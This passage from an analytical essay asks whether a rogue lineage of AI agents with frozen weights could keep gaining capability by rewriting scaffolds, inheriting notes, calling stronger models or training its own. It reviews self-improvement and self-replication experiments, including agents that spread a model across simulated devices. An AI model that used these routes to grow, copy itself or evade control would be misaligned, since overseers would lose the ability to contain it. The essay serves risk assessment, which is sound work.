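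So a plateau in a rogue lineage's capability would not show that it had reached the limit set by its weights. One more useful script might start another period of rapid improvement. In principle this could happen many times, with each new tool making the next one easier to write.

### How much the second assumption assumes

M2 is the most important step of the argument, and it comes very close to assuming the conclusion. If V*(W) is the best quality that any available scaffold can get from the weights, then by definition changing the scaffold can't take the agent beyond it.

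A limit of this kind also exists trivially, because quality is a number between 0 and 1 and any collection of such numbers has a least upper bound. Every model therefore has a V*(W), but it may equal 1, and then frozen weights impose no restriction beyond the maximum of the scale. The argument is interesting only if V*(W) is well below what other weights could achieve. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues recognise that their theory needs a limit that scaffolding alone can't pass. They propose an experiment that holds the model fixed and varies its scaffold, but they have not run it.

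The proof also doesn't determine how high the ceiling is. The coding agent might already perform at 95% of what its weights allow, or its present tools might let it reach only a small fraction of that. Corollary 4 is consistent with both possibilities, though they differ greatly in how dangerous a fixed-weight lineage could become.

The proof also doesn't establish how quickly an agent approaches the ceiling. An agent that closes a fifth of the remaining gap in each round covers half the distance in a little over three rounds. If it closed only a thousandth, it would need nearly 700 rounds, and its progress over a few dozen would look almost linear. If a lineage would take decades to approach its ceiling, the ceiling provides little reassurance about the next year.

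The comparison with the craftsman doesn't settle the matter. No tool makes his hands more dexterous, but he can use them to build a lathe that cuts metal more accurately than any hand, and then use the lathe to make parts for a better one. The quality of the finished work is what matters, and his dexterity limits it much less than one might expect. There are many similar cases in software. For example, a language model that can't reliably multiply two twenty-digit numbers can write a one-line program that does so perfectly.

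### Slowing down without a limit

The gains per round must shrink if their total has a limit, but they can also shrink when it has none. Suppose the gain in round t is 0.1/t, so that the first round adds 0.1, the second 0.05 and the tenth 0.01. If the score has no maximum, the total eventually exceeds any given number, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The total grows very slowly, though, passing 0.4 at round 31 and 1 only after more than 12,000 rounds.

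The tenth round gains 0.010 here, compared with 0.011 in the earlier example that levels off at 0.9. With only ten noisy measurements, an observer would struggle to tell an agent near its limit from one with no limit. The bacterial fitness curve posed the same problem.

This case also exposes a gap in Proposition 3. Under its second half, quality grows without bound if every round gains at least some fixed amount c. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues infer that a scaffold that expands while its gains shrink "still levels off". This is correct on a scale with a maximum, but on an open-ended scale, gains of 0.1/t are a counterexample because they shrink every round and still add up without limit. The proposition covers agents with a fixed ceiling and agents with steady gains, but not the cases between them.

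Its second half also conflicts with the setup, in which quality never exceeds 1. An agent that starts at 0.5 and gains 0.01 per round reaches this maximum after 50 rounds, so steady gains can't continue forever in the system the paper defines. Divergence can occur only without the maximum, but dropping it also removes the proof that the agent levels off, unless M2 supplies a ceiling on the new scale.

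Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues compare a bounded score to an exam marked out of a hundred, where later revision can only earn the marks still missing. For open-ended measures, such as how many transactions a program handles per second, they offer three informal reasons to expect a slowdown: the agent overfits to a fixed set of tests, the remaining mistakes are harder to fix, and the agent learns to game the score. They say the last corrupts the measurement and does not limit capability, and they have not turned any of the three into a proof.

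A plateau on a benchmark with a maximum score of 100% is therefore poor evidence that the weights set a ceiling. As in Hintze's simple game, scores must level off even if the agent's capability keeps rising. To detect a ceiling, researchers would need to see the agent stop improving on tasks it is still far from mastering.

### A fixed model can run any algorithm

The strongest objection to M2 comes from the theory of computation. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a short list of rules to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. A universal Turing machine can run any program that any other computer can, given enough tape and time. If a language model with fixed weights can act as one, a suitable scaffold could make it carry out any algorithm, including that of a much stronger AI.

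Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed that an existing model can run any algorithm given enough external memory. On its own, a model that always produces the same output for the same input and reads only a limited amount of text can be in only finitely many states, so there are algorithms it can't run. Schuurmans connected Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model, to an external memory, so that the model acted as a computer's processor and the memory as its RAM. In each cycle, a simple program fetches a prompt from memory and inserts the stored values it needs. The model answers with an instruction, and the program stores the result and selects the next prompt.

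Schuurmans used this arrangement to simulate a universal Turing machine with 15 states and 2 symbols, without changing the model's weights. The model only has to handle 29 cases. He set it to always choose its most likely output, tested all 29 and found every answer correct. Since the same prompt always produces the same answer, the simulation never makes a mistake, however long it runs.

Later work removed some of the outside help. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) considered the earlier result weaker because the external program did part of the computing. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, they instead let the model append its output to a growing string and read that string from the beginning, a few symbols at a time. With a single system prompt, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly applied all 2,027 rules of a universal system.

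Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved a more general result about prompts. A single transformer of fixed size can compute any computable function if its prompt contains a description of the right program. A calculation that takes a Turing machine t steps needs only on the order of t log t steps of written reasoning. However, they constructed this transformer for the proof and assumed that its arithmetic is exact, and no company has trained it.

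If M2 covers every scaffold that could exist, these results refute it in any useful sense. With unlimited memory and time, one set of weights can do whatever another can, so V*(W) is the same for both. One could object that this would make weights irrelevant, when some models are obviously more capable than others.

In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) found that even untrained models with random weights can simulate a universal machine. They left the random model unchanged and trained two small networks to translate the machine's symbols into inputs that produced the right outputs. These networks arguably perform some of the computation. Still, if an untrained model is universal too, universality can't be what makes a trained model capable. They conclude that training improves "programmability", meaning how easily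 someone can find a prompt that produces the desired behavior.

Given this distinction, a weaker version of M2 still holds. The assumption covers only scaffolds that the model can construct, and a model with random weights can't construct any. A suitable prompt may exist for every task, but the agent has to find it, and its weights strongly affect what it finds. Even researchers had difficulty finding prompts that worked. Schuurmans reports that the behavior was brittle, some models failed, and he could not get reliable answers to instructions of the form "if this, then that, otherwise something else".

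The other obstacle is time. A stronger model with 500 billion weights performs roughly a trillion arithmetic operations to produce one token, about two for each weight. If the agent tried to work through those calculations by writing them out as text at 100 operations per second, a generous speed for a language model doing arithmetic in words, it would need more than 300 years for a single token. It would also need a copy of the stronger model's weights, and anyone who has those can run them directly on a graphics chip.

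V*(W) is therefore well defined only for a stated budget of time, memory and money. Universality removes the ceiling if that budget is unlimited. A ceiling very probably exists under any realistic budget, but it rises as the budget grows. It also depends on which steps the model can perform and how reliably it performs them.

### Reliability and budget

Suppose a repair takes 100 steps, the coding agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the whole repair. If mistakes are independent, the chance of success is

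0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Now the agent writes a checker that catches nine errors in ten and lets it correct them. The error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of success becomes

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

Using some extra computation, the agent now usually completes a task that it used to fail most of the time, even though its weights are no better than before. By the definition of capability used here, it has become more capable.

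*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system called MAKER that used this approach to solve a 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. According to *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), MAKER divides the task into single steps, has the model vote on each one, and accepts a move once it leads its rivals by a set number of votes, k.

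The mathematics of voting shows why so little repetition is enough. If each vote is correct with probability p, and all wrong votes support the same wrong move (the worst case), the chance of accepting the wrong move is

1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))ᵏ)

With p = 99% and k = 3, this is about one in a million. Without voting, the model would have practically no chance of making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. With k = 3 its chance is about 34%, and with k = 4 it is about 99%. In both voting cases, the average number of votes per step is only slightly above k.

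These calculations assume that errors are independent. If the model misunderstands a particular step, it may give the same wrong answer every time, and voting then makes the error more certain. The puzzle avoids this problem because a simple known procedure determines every correct move, but nobody can list in advance the steps for finding an unknown flaw in a large program. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* considers checks that can be trusted when they certify a result, and explicitly excludes general debate between models because their messages can be persuasive and wrong.

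A capped score can also be misleading about reliability. Suppose that each round of scaffold improvement halves the coding agent's error rate per step. Its accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.5%, then to 99.75%, and so on. The gains shrink towards zero and never total more than one percentage point, as Theorem 2 requires. But the length of task that the agent completes half the time grows exponentially, doubling every round from 69 steps at the start to about 71,000 after ten rounds.

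Whether this could continue depends on the errors that remain. If one step in 10,000 contains a mistake that neither the model nor any checker it can build will recognise, the agent has at best an even chance of completing a task of about 6,900 steps. The weights do set this kind of ceiling. Checking also matters when a task needs an idea that the model produces once in a million attempts. An agent with a good checker and a large budget may eventually find the idea, but without a checker it would not know which attempt was right.

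This makes M2 more concrete than it was in its original form. Fixed weights limit an agent because there are mistakes it can't detect and ideas it almost never has. They matter much less where results are easy to check, as in much of programming, than in work such as long-term planning, where an error may take months to show.

### When a tool is another model

The argument also needs a clear boundary between weights and scaffold, but some tools let the scaffold use another model's weights. Suppose the coding agent keeps its own weights W but learns to send difficult bugs to a stronger model on another server. The call to that model is just a few lines of code in the agent's scaffold. If those lines count as part of C, the agent can exceed anything W could have achieved with ordinary software. V*(W) is then at least as high as the other model's performance on every bug the agent can pass on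 successfully, so it no longer measures what W can do alone.

A training program raises the same difficulty. The agent could use one to train a small separate model that predicts which tests fail at random, or to fine-tune a copy of itself. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues discuss SEAL, a system that trains a model to write the data for its own fine-tuning, as an example in which the scaffold changes the weights. They accept that Corollary 4 doesn't apply here, because the system has used its scaffold to raise V*(W).

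The sensible solution is to count all learned weights that do a substantial part of the agent's work, wherever they are stored. Under this rule, an agent that relies on a stronger second model belongs to a weight-switching lineage, even if it never deletes its first model. An agent that trains its own model belongs to a fine-tuning lineage. The small predictor of random test failures is a borderline case, but it would hardly matter unless the agent came to depend on it for difficult work.

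With this definition, the ceiling argument is coherent but applies to fewer agents. An agent that can write software can write a training program, and one that can use the internet can call or download another model. A capable agent's weights therefore stay fixed only while it lacks the chips, money, data, access or skill to change them.

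## What rewriting the scaffold has gained on the same weights

In several recent experiments, AI agents have edited their own scaffolds while their weights stayed the same. None of these agents was rogue, but they changed their tools and instructions, tested the new versions and built on the ones that worked, as a rogue lineage with fixed weights would have to do. Some gains were large, and much of the improvement often came early. It is harder to tell whether the weights contributed to the later slowdowns.

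### Eighty generations of a coding agent

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent rewrite its own code. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only if it can prove the change is an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible for real software, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

It starts with an archive that contains a single, deliberately simple agent. This agent has a tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. Each iteration then has four steps:

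1. A fixed program chooses a parent from the archive. It favors agents with high scores and few children, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks and proposes a feature that might help.
3. The parent writes this feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, and promising agents attempt more tasks so that their scores are more reliable.

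After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in Python projects, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had begun to view selected lines instead of whole files, to make several attempts at a task and pick the best, and to take earlier attempts into account. A competent engineer would probably have added most of these features. The best agent on SWE-bench performed about as well as the best human-designed open-source agent, so a good part of the gain was catching up with normal practice.

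Choosing the highest scorer also exaggerates the gain, since some agents score well on the selection tasks by chance. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark.

The SWE-bench run had not clearly levelled off when it ended. Two of the best agent's ancestors, from iterations 4 and 56, scored worse than their parents, but their descendants later overtook every earlier agent. So the run was still producing improvements in its last third. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have gained more. A single run took about two weeks.

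They also tried weaker versions of the search. When the original agent made all the edits, instead of the improved agents editing themselves, progress tapered off early and the best score was 39.0%. A search that always branched from the highest scorer reached 39.7%. One that kept only the latest working agent reached 23.0%. All these searches used the same weights. Someone who had seen only the weaker versions might have concluded that the model could not get past 40%, when the search was at fault. (The differences between the SWE-bench runs are not precise, though. Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for Polyglot.)

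The archive protects agents that currently perform badly but may have better descendants. A rogue lineage in the wild would have nothing to protect such agents, so a variant that earned less than its relatives for 20 generations might well run out of money before its descendants found the next improvement.

### Gains that carry over to other weights

A scaffold that improves several models probably contains something generally useful, such as a better editing tool, while one that improves only a single model may have fixed a problem the others didn't have. Zhang and colleagues tested this by running other models in the first and the best scaffold from each benchmark.

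| Benchmark and model | First scaffold | Best evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

On SWE-bench, the evolved scaffold carried over very well to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model was no better than its predecessor in the first scaffold but scored 9.5 points higher in the evolved one. A poor scaffold can therefore hide most of the difference between two sets of weights.

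Zhang and colleagues say that the Polyglot results also generalize across models, but gains of little more than one point are weak evidence for this. It seems more likely that the evolved scaffold fixed a problem that mainly affected o3-mini. Even after 80 iterations, o3-mini scored lower than either Claude model did in the initial scaffold, so on this benchmark better weights raised the score more than the entire search did.

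The Polyglot run is also an imperfect example of self-improvement by fixed weights, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the changes to the scaffold and o3-mini used the scaffold to solve the tasks. A lineage with only o3-mini would have had to write its own changes, which might have been worse.

### Seven improvements in eight days

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to a stronger agent. Its system, AIDE², improves a research agent that writes and tests code for tasks such as training a model or designing an algorithm. In 8 days, AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, between steps 2 and 85. The agent's average score on the selection tasks rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Of two repeat runs, one accepted only two rewrites and the other only four.

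Every version of the agent had the same dollar budget for each task, so the later versions could not do better by spending more. Part of their gain came from using shorter prompts. The first agent put its full history into each prompt, so its prompts grew as the work went on. The final agent used short summaries, and its prompts were typically 7 to 50 times smaller, depending on the benchmark. It also divided its effort among five general strategies instead of always refining the best solution so far.

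*Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that a better scaffold can help more than extra computation. On 30 synthetic research tasks, agents with improved scaffolds won more head-to-head comparisons than agents that used higher reasoning settings. These comparisons show which result is better, but not how much harder a task the winner could complete.

AIDE²'s gains also extended to four benchmarks that played no part in choosing the rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues compared the first agent, the agents accepted at steps 47 and 85, and the agent that their company, Weco AI, had developed over two years:

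| Benchmark | First agent | Step 47 | Step 85 | Human-developed agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (contest problems in optimization) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

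The scales differ, but in three of the four rows nearly all the improvement had come by step 47, and the next 38 steps added nothing clearly larger than the measurement error. ALE-Bench, the fourth, continued to rise noticeably.

An agent that gets better at research might also get better at improving agents, which could speed up its progress again. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by letting the step-47 agent make the rewrites in three new runs, while the human-developed agent made them in three others. All six runs started from the step-47 agent and lasted 50 steps. The average final scores were 0.780 and 0.782 respectively, so by this measure the improved agent was no better at improving agents. Its runs got close to their final score after about 20 steps instead of 40, but three runs each are too few to tell whether this was chance.

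The original run and the averages of both later groups all ended close to 0.78, perhaps because Gemini 3 Flash, the model that did the tasks, had little left to gain at that budget. But the runs also shared a design, a set of tasks and an ancestor, so the search might have stalled near the same score for another reason.

*Frontier-Eng* (2026), a benchmark of engineering problems, gives some idea of how much the search method can affect a plateau, although its agents look for better solutions rather than better scaffolds. With the search method ABMCTS, Claude Opus 4.6 made 89% of its total improvement in the first quarter of a typical run. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b made 99% of its improvement that early, and its longest stretch without progress covered 72% of the run. With another method, ShinkaEvolve, improvements came later and plateaus were shorter.

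### When the model has to write its own improvements

AIDE² used one model, Claude Opus 4.7, to rewrite the scaffold and a cheaper one to work inside it. In *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agents*, Xue and Yang (2026) varied the model that does the rewriting. In their experiments, a target model solves tasks using a skill, a document of reusable instructions. An optimizer model revises the skill based on how the target performs.

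Xue and Yang compared two ways of organizing the revisions. In SkillOpt, a fixed procedure sets when the optimizer runs tests, what kind of edit it makes and which versions it keeps. Open-ended optimization leaves these choices to the optimizer. With GPT-5.5 as optimizer, the open-ended method won seven of eight comparisons and tied the other. With Qwen3.5-27B, a medium-sized model, it lost both comparisons but still improved on the starting skill. The small Qwen3.5-4B could not produce a valid command without the fixed procedure.

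The small model solved the tasks in every comparison between optimizers, so the results show how the same weights perform with skills from different writers. On SearchQA, a question-answering benchmark, Qwen3.5-4B scored 66.9% with the starting skill and 65.8% after revising the skill itself under the fixed procedure. With the skill that GPT-5.5 developed by the open-ended method, it scored 75.1%. The small model could therefore use a better skill than it could write, and a fixed-weight lineage might stop improving for the same reason. But a skill is a document, so a lineage could copy one written by a stronger model.

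Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite the contrast between strong and medium optimizers as the pattern their ceiling theory predicts. The contrast is consistent with the theory, but it mostly shows that better models are better at searching for improvements and doesn't show where that search must end.

Comparing target models gives more direct evidence that weights matter. In the next table, GPT-5.5 wrote all the improved skills with the open-ended method. In the GPT-5.5 columns, the same weights therefore both wrote and used the skills, much as they would in a fixed-weight lineage.

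| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-4B, starting skill | Qwen3.5-4B, improved skill | GPT-5.5, starting skill | GPT-5.5, improved skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | 66.9% | 75.1% | 78.6% | 87.1% |
| SpreadsheetBench | 21.1% | 24.6% | 39.6% | 76.1% |
| OfficeQA | 26.2% | 30.8% | 58.7% | 72.7% |
| LiveMathematicianBench | 30.6% | 65.3% | 38.7% | 68.5% |

On the mathematics benchmark, the right instructions nearly closed the gap between a small model and one of the strongest models of early 2026. On the spreadsheet benchmark, instructions barely helped the small model, while GPT-5.5 almost doubled its score. SkillOpt and a third method, an evolutionary search called GEPA, also left the small model below 25% there. This is about the closest the evidence comes to showing a ceiling set by the weights, because the small model stopped improving when it was still far from mastering the tasks, and another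 model could learn to do them. But the experiment changed only a written skill, and a new tool for reading spreadsheets might have helped the small model more than any instructions.

The strongest models can gain from editing their own scaffolds, even when those scaffolds are already good. In *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), six frontier models each proposed, carried out and judged changes to their own scaffold, with no other model involved. Their scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks for agents that work through a command line, rose by 5.6 to 9.2 points. Claude Opus 5 started at 84.5%, so even the smallest gain would have removed more than a third of its failures. But it had at most 15.5 points left to gain, so this benchmark will soon be useless for finding a limit to these gains.

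### Skills that agents write for themselves

A lineage would presumably spend much of its effort writing instructions for its descendants. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how useful such instructions are on 87 tasks from fields such as software engineering, finance and natural science. Experts wrote the instructions, called skills, for these kinds of work without seeing the answers to the particular tasks. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, the skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

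With three of these combinations, the agents also wrote their own skills. One session, instructed not to solve the task directly, read the task and wrote a skill. A fresh session then tried to solve the task with only that skill.

| Model and harness | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
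| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The models did worse with their own skills than with none. An earlier edition of the benchmark had found a smaller loss, 1.3 points on average, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of research on agent skills. When Li and colleagues examined individual attempts, they found that the second session often never opened the skill. In other cases, writing the skill used up time that the agent needed for the task. A skill could also pass on a mistake. In a task about a 3D scan, a self-written skill confidently told the agent to treat the coordinates as millimetres and convert them. The agent did so without question, and its answer was wrong by a factor of a thousand. (The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well.)

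The test was unusually unfavorable to self-written notes, so this result is weaker evidence against a lineage that depends on them than it looks. *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out that the agents wrote their skills after seeing a task and used them immediately, rather than collecting them in advance for unseen tasks. More importantly, the agents had no chance to see whether their instructions worked and then revise them.

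Repeated revision seems to make a big difference. *Skill∞* (2026) describes a system that starts with a generic skill and keeps improving it. On SkillsBench, agents using its skills succeeded 60.7% of the time, compared with 56.4% for human-written skills, 45.5% for no skills and 42.9% for skills that agents wrote in the ordinary way. Xue and Yang saw the same contrast on mathematics, where GPT-5.5's score fell from 38.7% to 34.7% when it rewrote its own skill once without running any tasks, but reached 68.5% when it could test its changes.

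So a frozen model can write instructions that help it greatly, if it can find out which ones work. A rogue lineage might not be able to find this out for tasks such as avoiding detection, because one failed experiment could prevent it from running any more.

### How much better weights a scaffold is worth

The same weights can also score quite differently in different harnesses. Li and colleagues ran three models, each in its developer's own harness and in OpenHands, an open-source harness that works with many companies' models. With human-written skills, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 61.2% of the tasks in Claude Code but 53.1% in OpenHands, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 60.8% in Gemini CLI but 52.8% in OpenHands. GPT-5.5 scored about the same in Codex (66.5%) and OpenHands (67.3%).

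Without skills, Claude scored only 0.9 points higher in its developer's harness and Gemini only 2.2 points higher in its own developer's, so most of the difference came from how well they used the skills. Li and colleagues attribute this to how each harness finds skills, prompts the model and runs its tools.

A test in a single harness can therefore underestimate a model by about eight points. The comparison is weaker evidence about self-improvement, because the models did not write these harnesses.

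Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing scaffolds with weights, because the same ten points may be easy to gain on one benchmark and very hard on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues proposed a common measure in 2023, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is the factor by which developers would have to increase a model's training computation to get the same benefit. If P(C) is the score of a model trained with computation C, and P′(C) is its score after the improvement, the gain is the number k for which

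P(kC) = P′(C)

For example, if a new tool raises a model's score from 40% to 50%, and a plain model would need five times the training computation to reach 50%, the tool has a compute-equivalent gain of 5. Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the improvements they surveyed had gains of more than 5, and some more than 20. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they come from much weaker models, and some of the improvements included fine-tuning, which changes the weights. The measure also can't be applied if no amount of training would let the plain model do the task, for instance because the task requires information from the internet.

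Results from 2026 allow a cruder comparison, between particular models instead of amounts of training. In the SkillsBench experiments, the open-weight model GLM 5.1 solved 32.7% of the tasks without skills (written instructions) and 58.4% with human-written ones. With skills, it therefore outscored GPT-5.5 without them, which solved 51.5% in the same harness. But GPT-5.5 reached 67.3% when it had the skills too.

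A fixed-weight lineage might overtake a stronger model that has a poor scaffold, but most good scaffolds are only text and code, so others can use them with better weights. The gains still make the lineage more capable, which is dangerous if the tasks are dangerous, but they don't necessarily give it a lasting advantage over defenders with stronger models.

### Four rounds with a frozen model

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues measured how much each round of work improved a frozen model's results. Their agent had four rounds to fix each of 55 real software bugs. They tested two models, Claude Sonnet and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, with three kinds of feedback about the previous attempt. They ran every combination of bug, model and feedback five times, for a total of 1,650 runs. The score for a task was the fraction of its tests that passed.

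The next table covers the three rounds after the first. It gives the average gain in the best score so far and, among runs that could still improve, the percentage that did. The percentage is useful because the average includes tasks the agent had already solved, which can only add zeros.

| | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, average gain | 0.156 | 0.068 | 0.029 |
| Sonnet, unfinished runs that improved | 41.6% | 35.7% | 22.4% |
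| Haiku, average gain | 0.097 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| Haiku, unfinished runs that improved | 15.5% | 6.5% | 8.9% |

Leaving out the solved tasks makes Sonnet's decline less steep but doesn't remove it. The remaining decline could occur because the easiest bugs drop out first, leaving a harder set after each round. The agent also stopped as soon as it solved a task, so nobody knows how further rounds on those tasks would have gone.

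Programmers' changes also get smaller as they work. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues examined 401 sessions of real AI-assisted development and found that each saved set of changes tended to be about 77% as large as the one before. In 9,395 sessions from before AI tools, the figure was 86%. People usually make large changes first and polish them later, so shrinking changes don't show that they have reached the limit of their ability.

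The choice of model had a much clearer effect than revision, and explained about half the variance in the results. By the strictest standard, which required every test to pass, Sonnet fixed 71% to 75% of the bugs across the kinds of feedback, and Haiku fixed 29% to 38%. The kind of feedback had no detectable effect, but the experiment was too small to rule one out.

The main weakness of these results for the question of fixed weights is that the agent revised its repairs but not its scaffold. It had the same tools in round 4 as in round 1, so the results don't show how much a fixed-weight lineage could gain by building better tools between rounds.

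### The experiment that nobody has run

None of these studies has measured V*(W). Their searches for better scaffolds ended because time or money ran out, or because scores approached the benchmark's maximum. Where progress stalled earlier, as in the weaker versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a better search with the same weights went further. The evidence supports expecting large early gains and frequent slowdowns, but not any particular limit.

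Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment that would come closer. It would give the same model four scaffolds in turn. The agent has no tools in the first, can run tests in the second, and can also search the code in the third. In the fourth, it can write new tools during a run and keep them for later rounds. Every run would use the same set of tasks and continue for the full number of rounds, even after a success.

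They would record the gain per round and the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in k attempts. The second measure matters because a better scaffold might only help the agent solve the same tasks in fewer attempts. The tools would have extended what the model can do if the share levelled off at a higher value with each scaffold, but not if it stayed the same with all four. If the agent that writes its own tools levelled off and then started to improve again, its plateau would not have been a limit of the weights.

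Even the last result would apply only to the scaffolds the researchers had tried in a limited number of attempts. To tell whether the weights or the search set the limit, they would also have to run the experiment with a stronger model, then give its best tools to the weaker one. If the weaker model still failed the same tasks with those tools, the cause would much more likely be its weights than its inability to invent the tools.

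## Inherited notes, more copies and more computing power

A lineage with fixed weights can become more capable without redesigning its agents. Its members can leave notes for their successors, and it can run more copies at once and let each one spend more computation on a task. None of this requires an agent that can improve its own code, so even a fairly weak model could try it.

### Notes passed down in a replication study

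In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman tested inherited notes as part of *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study of AI that might spread across cheap household devices. They asked agents to get a language model running on unfamiliar hardware, which a replicator would have to do on every new machine. Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters, succeeded on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried.

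According to *Claude团队又搞事*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, the first generation of agents succeeded in 45% of attempts. When an agent failed or got stuck, the researchers' program started a new one and gave it the old one's debugging notes, error messages and list of strategies already tried. The researchers ran six generations without retraining the model, and the later ones succeeded in 61% to 84% of attempts.

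This is a large gain from a few pages of text, but we can't tell from a first figure and a range whether success was still rising in the sixth generation or had jumped in the second and then fluctuated. It's also unclear how general the lessons were, since a note about one machine's error messages may be useful only on that machine.

The researchers also let the small model consult Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model. This did not help, apparently because the small model could not work out what to ask. In Xue and Yang's experiments, a small model did benefit from a stronger one, but there the stronger model examined the failures itself and wrote the instructions. So a lineage's weights may limit how well it can use outside help, as well as what it can do alone.

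The study's full replication test used a much larger model, GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters. An agent running on it spread through all eight simulated devices on a test network in four of five trials, and through seven in the fifth. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* explains that this falls short of self-replication because GLM-5.2 was too big for the devices. It ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each of them. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. The agents that spread were therefore closer to prompt-only replicators, which depend on a model hosted elsewhere, than to a lineage that carries its own weights. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) reports that the researchers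 also left the devices unprotected and call the result an upper bound on real-world success.

The smallest model that can do the whole job is still too big to fit on cheap devices. Zhou and Freeman expect models of 30 billion parameters or fewer to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their historical rate. That forecast depends on somebody training better small models. They do not project that notes alone will bring small models to that level.

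### What gets lost between writer and reader

Information is lost when one agent relies on notes written by another. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) measured the loss in artificial worlds where the experimenters knew what an agent ought to pass on. All six models lost some information at a handoff. A chain of eight agents, each briefed by the one before, got as far as a single agent did in about four lives. Most of the loss arose because each agent based its note on the previous note. The limit on note length explained only part of the loss, and changing the agent did no harm in itself.

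A lineage could probably avoid some of this by keeping the original records. Portfolio's *Az emberihez hasonló „álmodással” kísérletezik az Anthropic az AI-ügynökeinél* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment with the video game Pokémon Red in which an agent wrote down the wrong location for a building and kept getting lost. Between sessions, the system compared the notes with the game log and corrected the mistake, and the agent then reached the next town. Without the log, the system would have had nothing to check the notes against.

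Better models also seem to keep better notes. After about ten thousand steps of the same game, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written nearly a million characters in more than 400 files and won one badge, while Claude Fable 5 had written about 40,000 characters in ten files and won four badges. Fable 5 is a stronger model in general, so the notes can't explain the whole difference in badges, but a successor would find ten files easier to use than 400.

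What an agent records matters too. *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026), a blog post, describes an experiment in which agents solved a stream of small puzzles that later returned in a slightly different form. Each wrong answer or request for an example used up part of a budget, and memory could reduce how much an agent used when a puzzle returned. Three agent frameworks, all running the same model, saved almost none of the budget with the notes they kept by default. One retrieved its notes almost every time a puzzle returned, but they contained general advice that made no difference to how much of the budget it used. When told to keep one working program per puzzle, the frameworks achieved between 17% and 62% of the savings possible from learning. This is a second-hand account of a narrow test, but it fits the earlier evidence that agents write useful instructions mainly when they can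 run them and see what happens.

### Human culture on an old genome

Human history is the best reason to think that inherited knowledge could make a fixed-weight lineage much more capable. People ten thousand years ago had nearly the same genome as people today, but they had no writing, metal tools or mathematics beyond simple counting. Almost everything we can do that they couldn't is something people worked out and taught to others. If a model's weights correspond to the genome, a lineage with fixed weights may be able to keep improving for thousands of generations.

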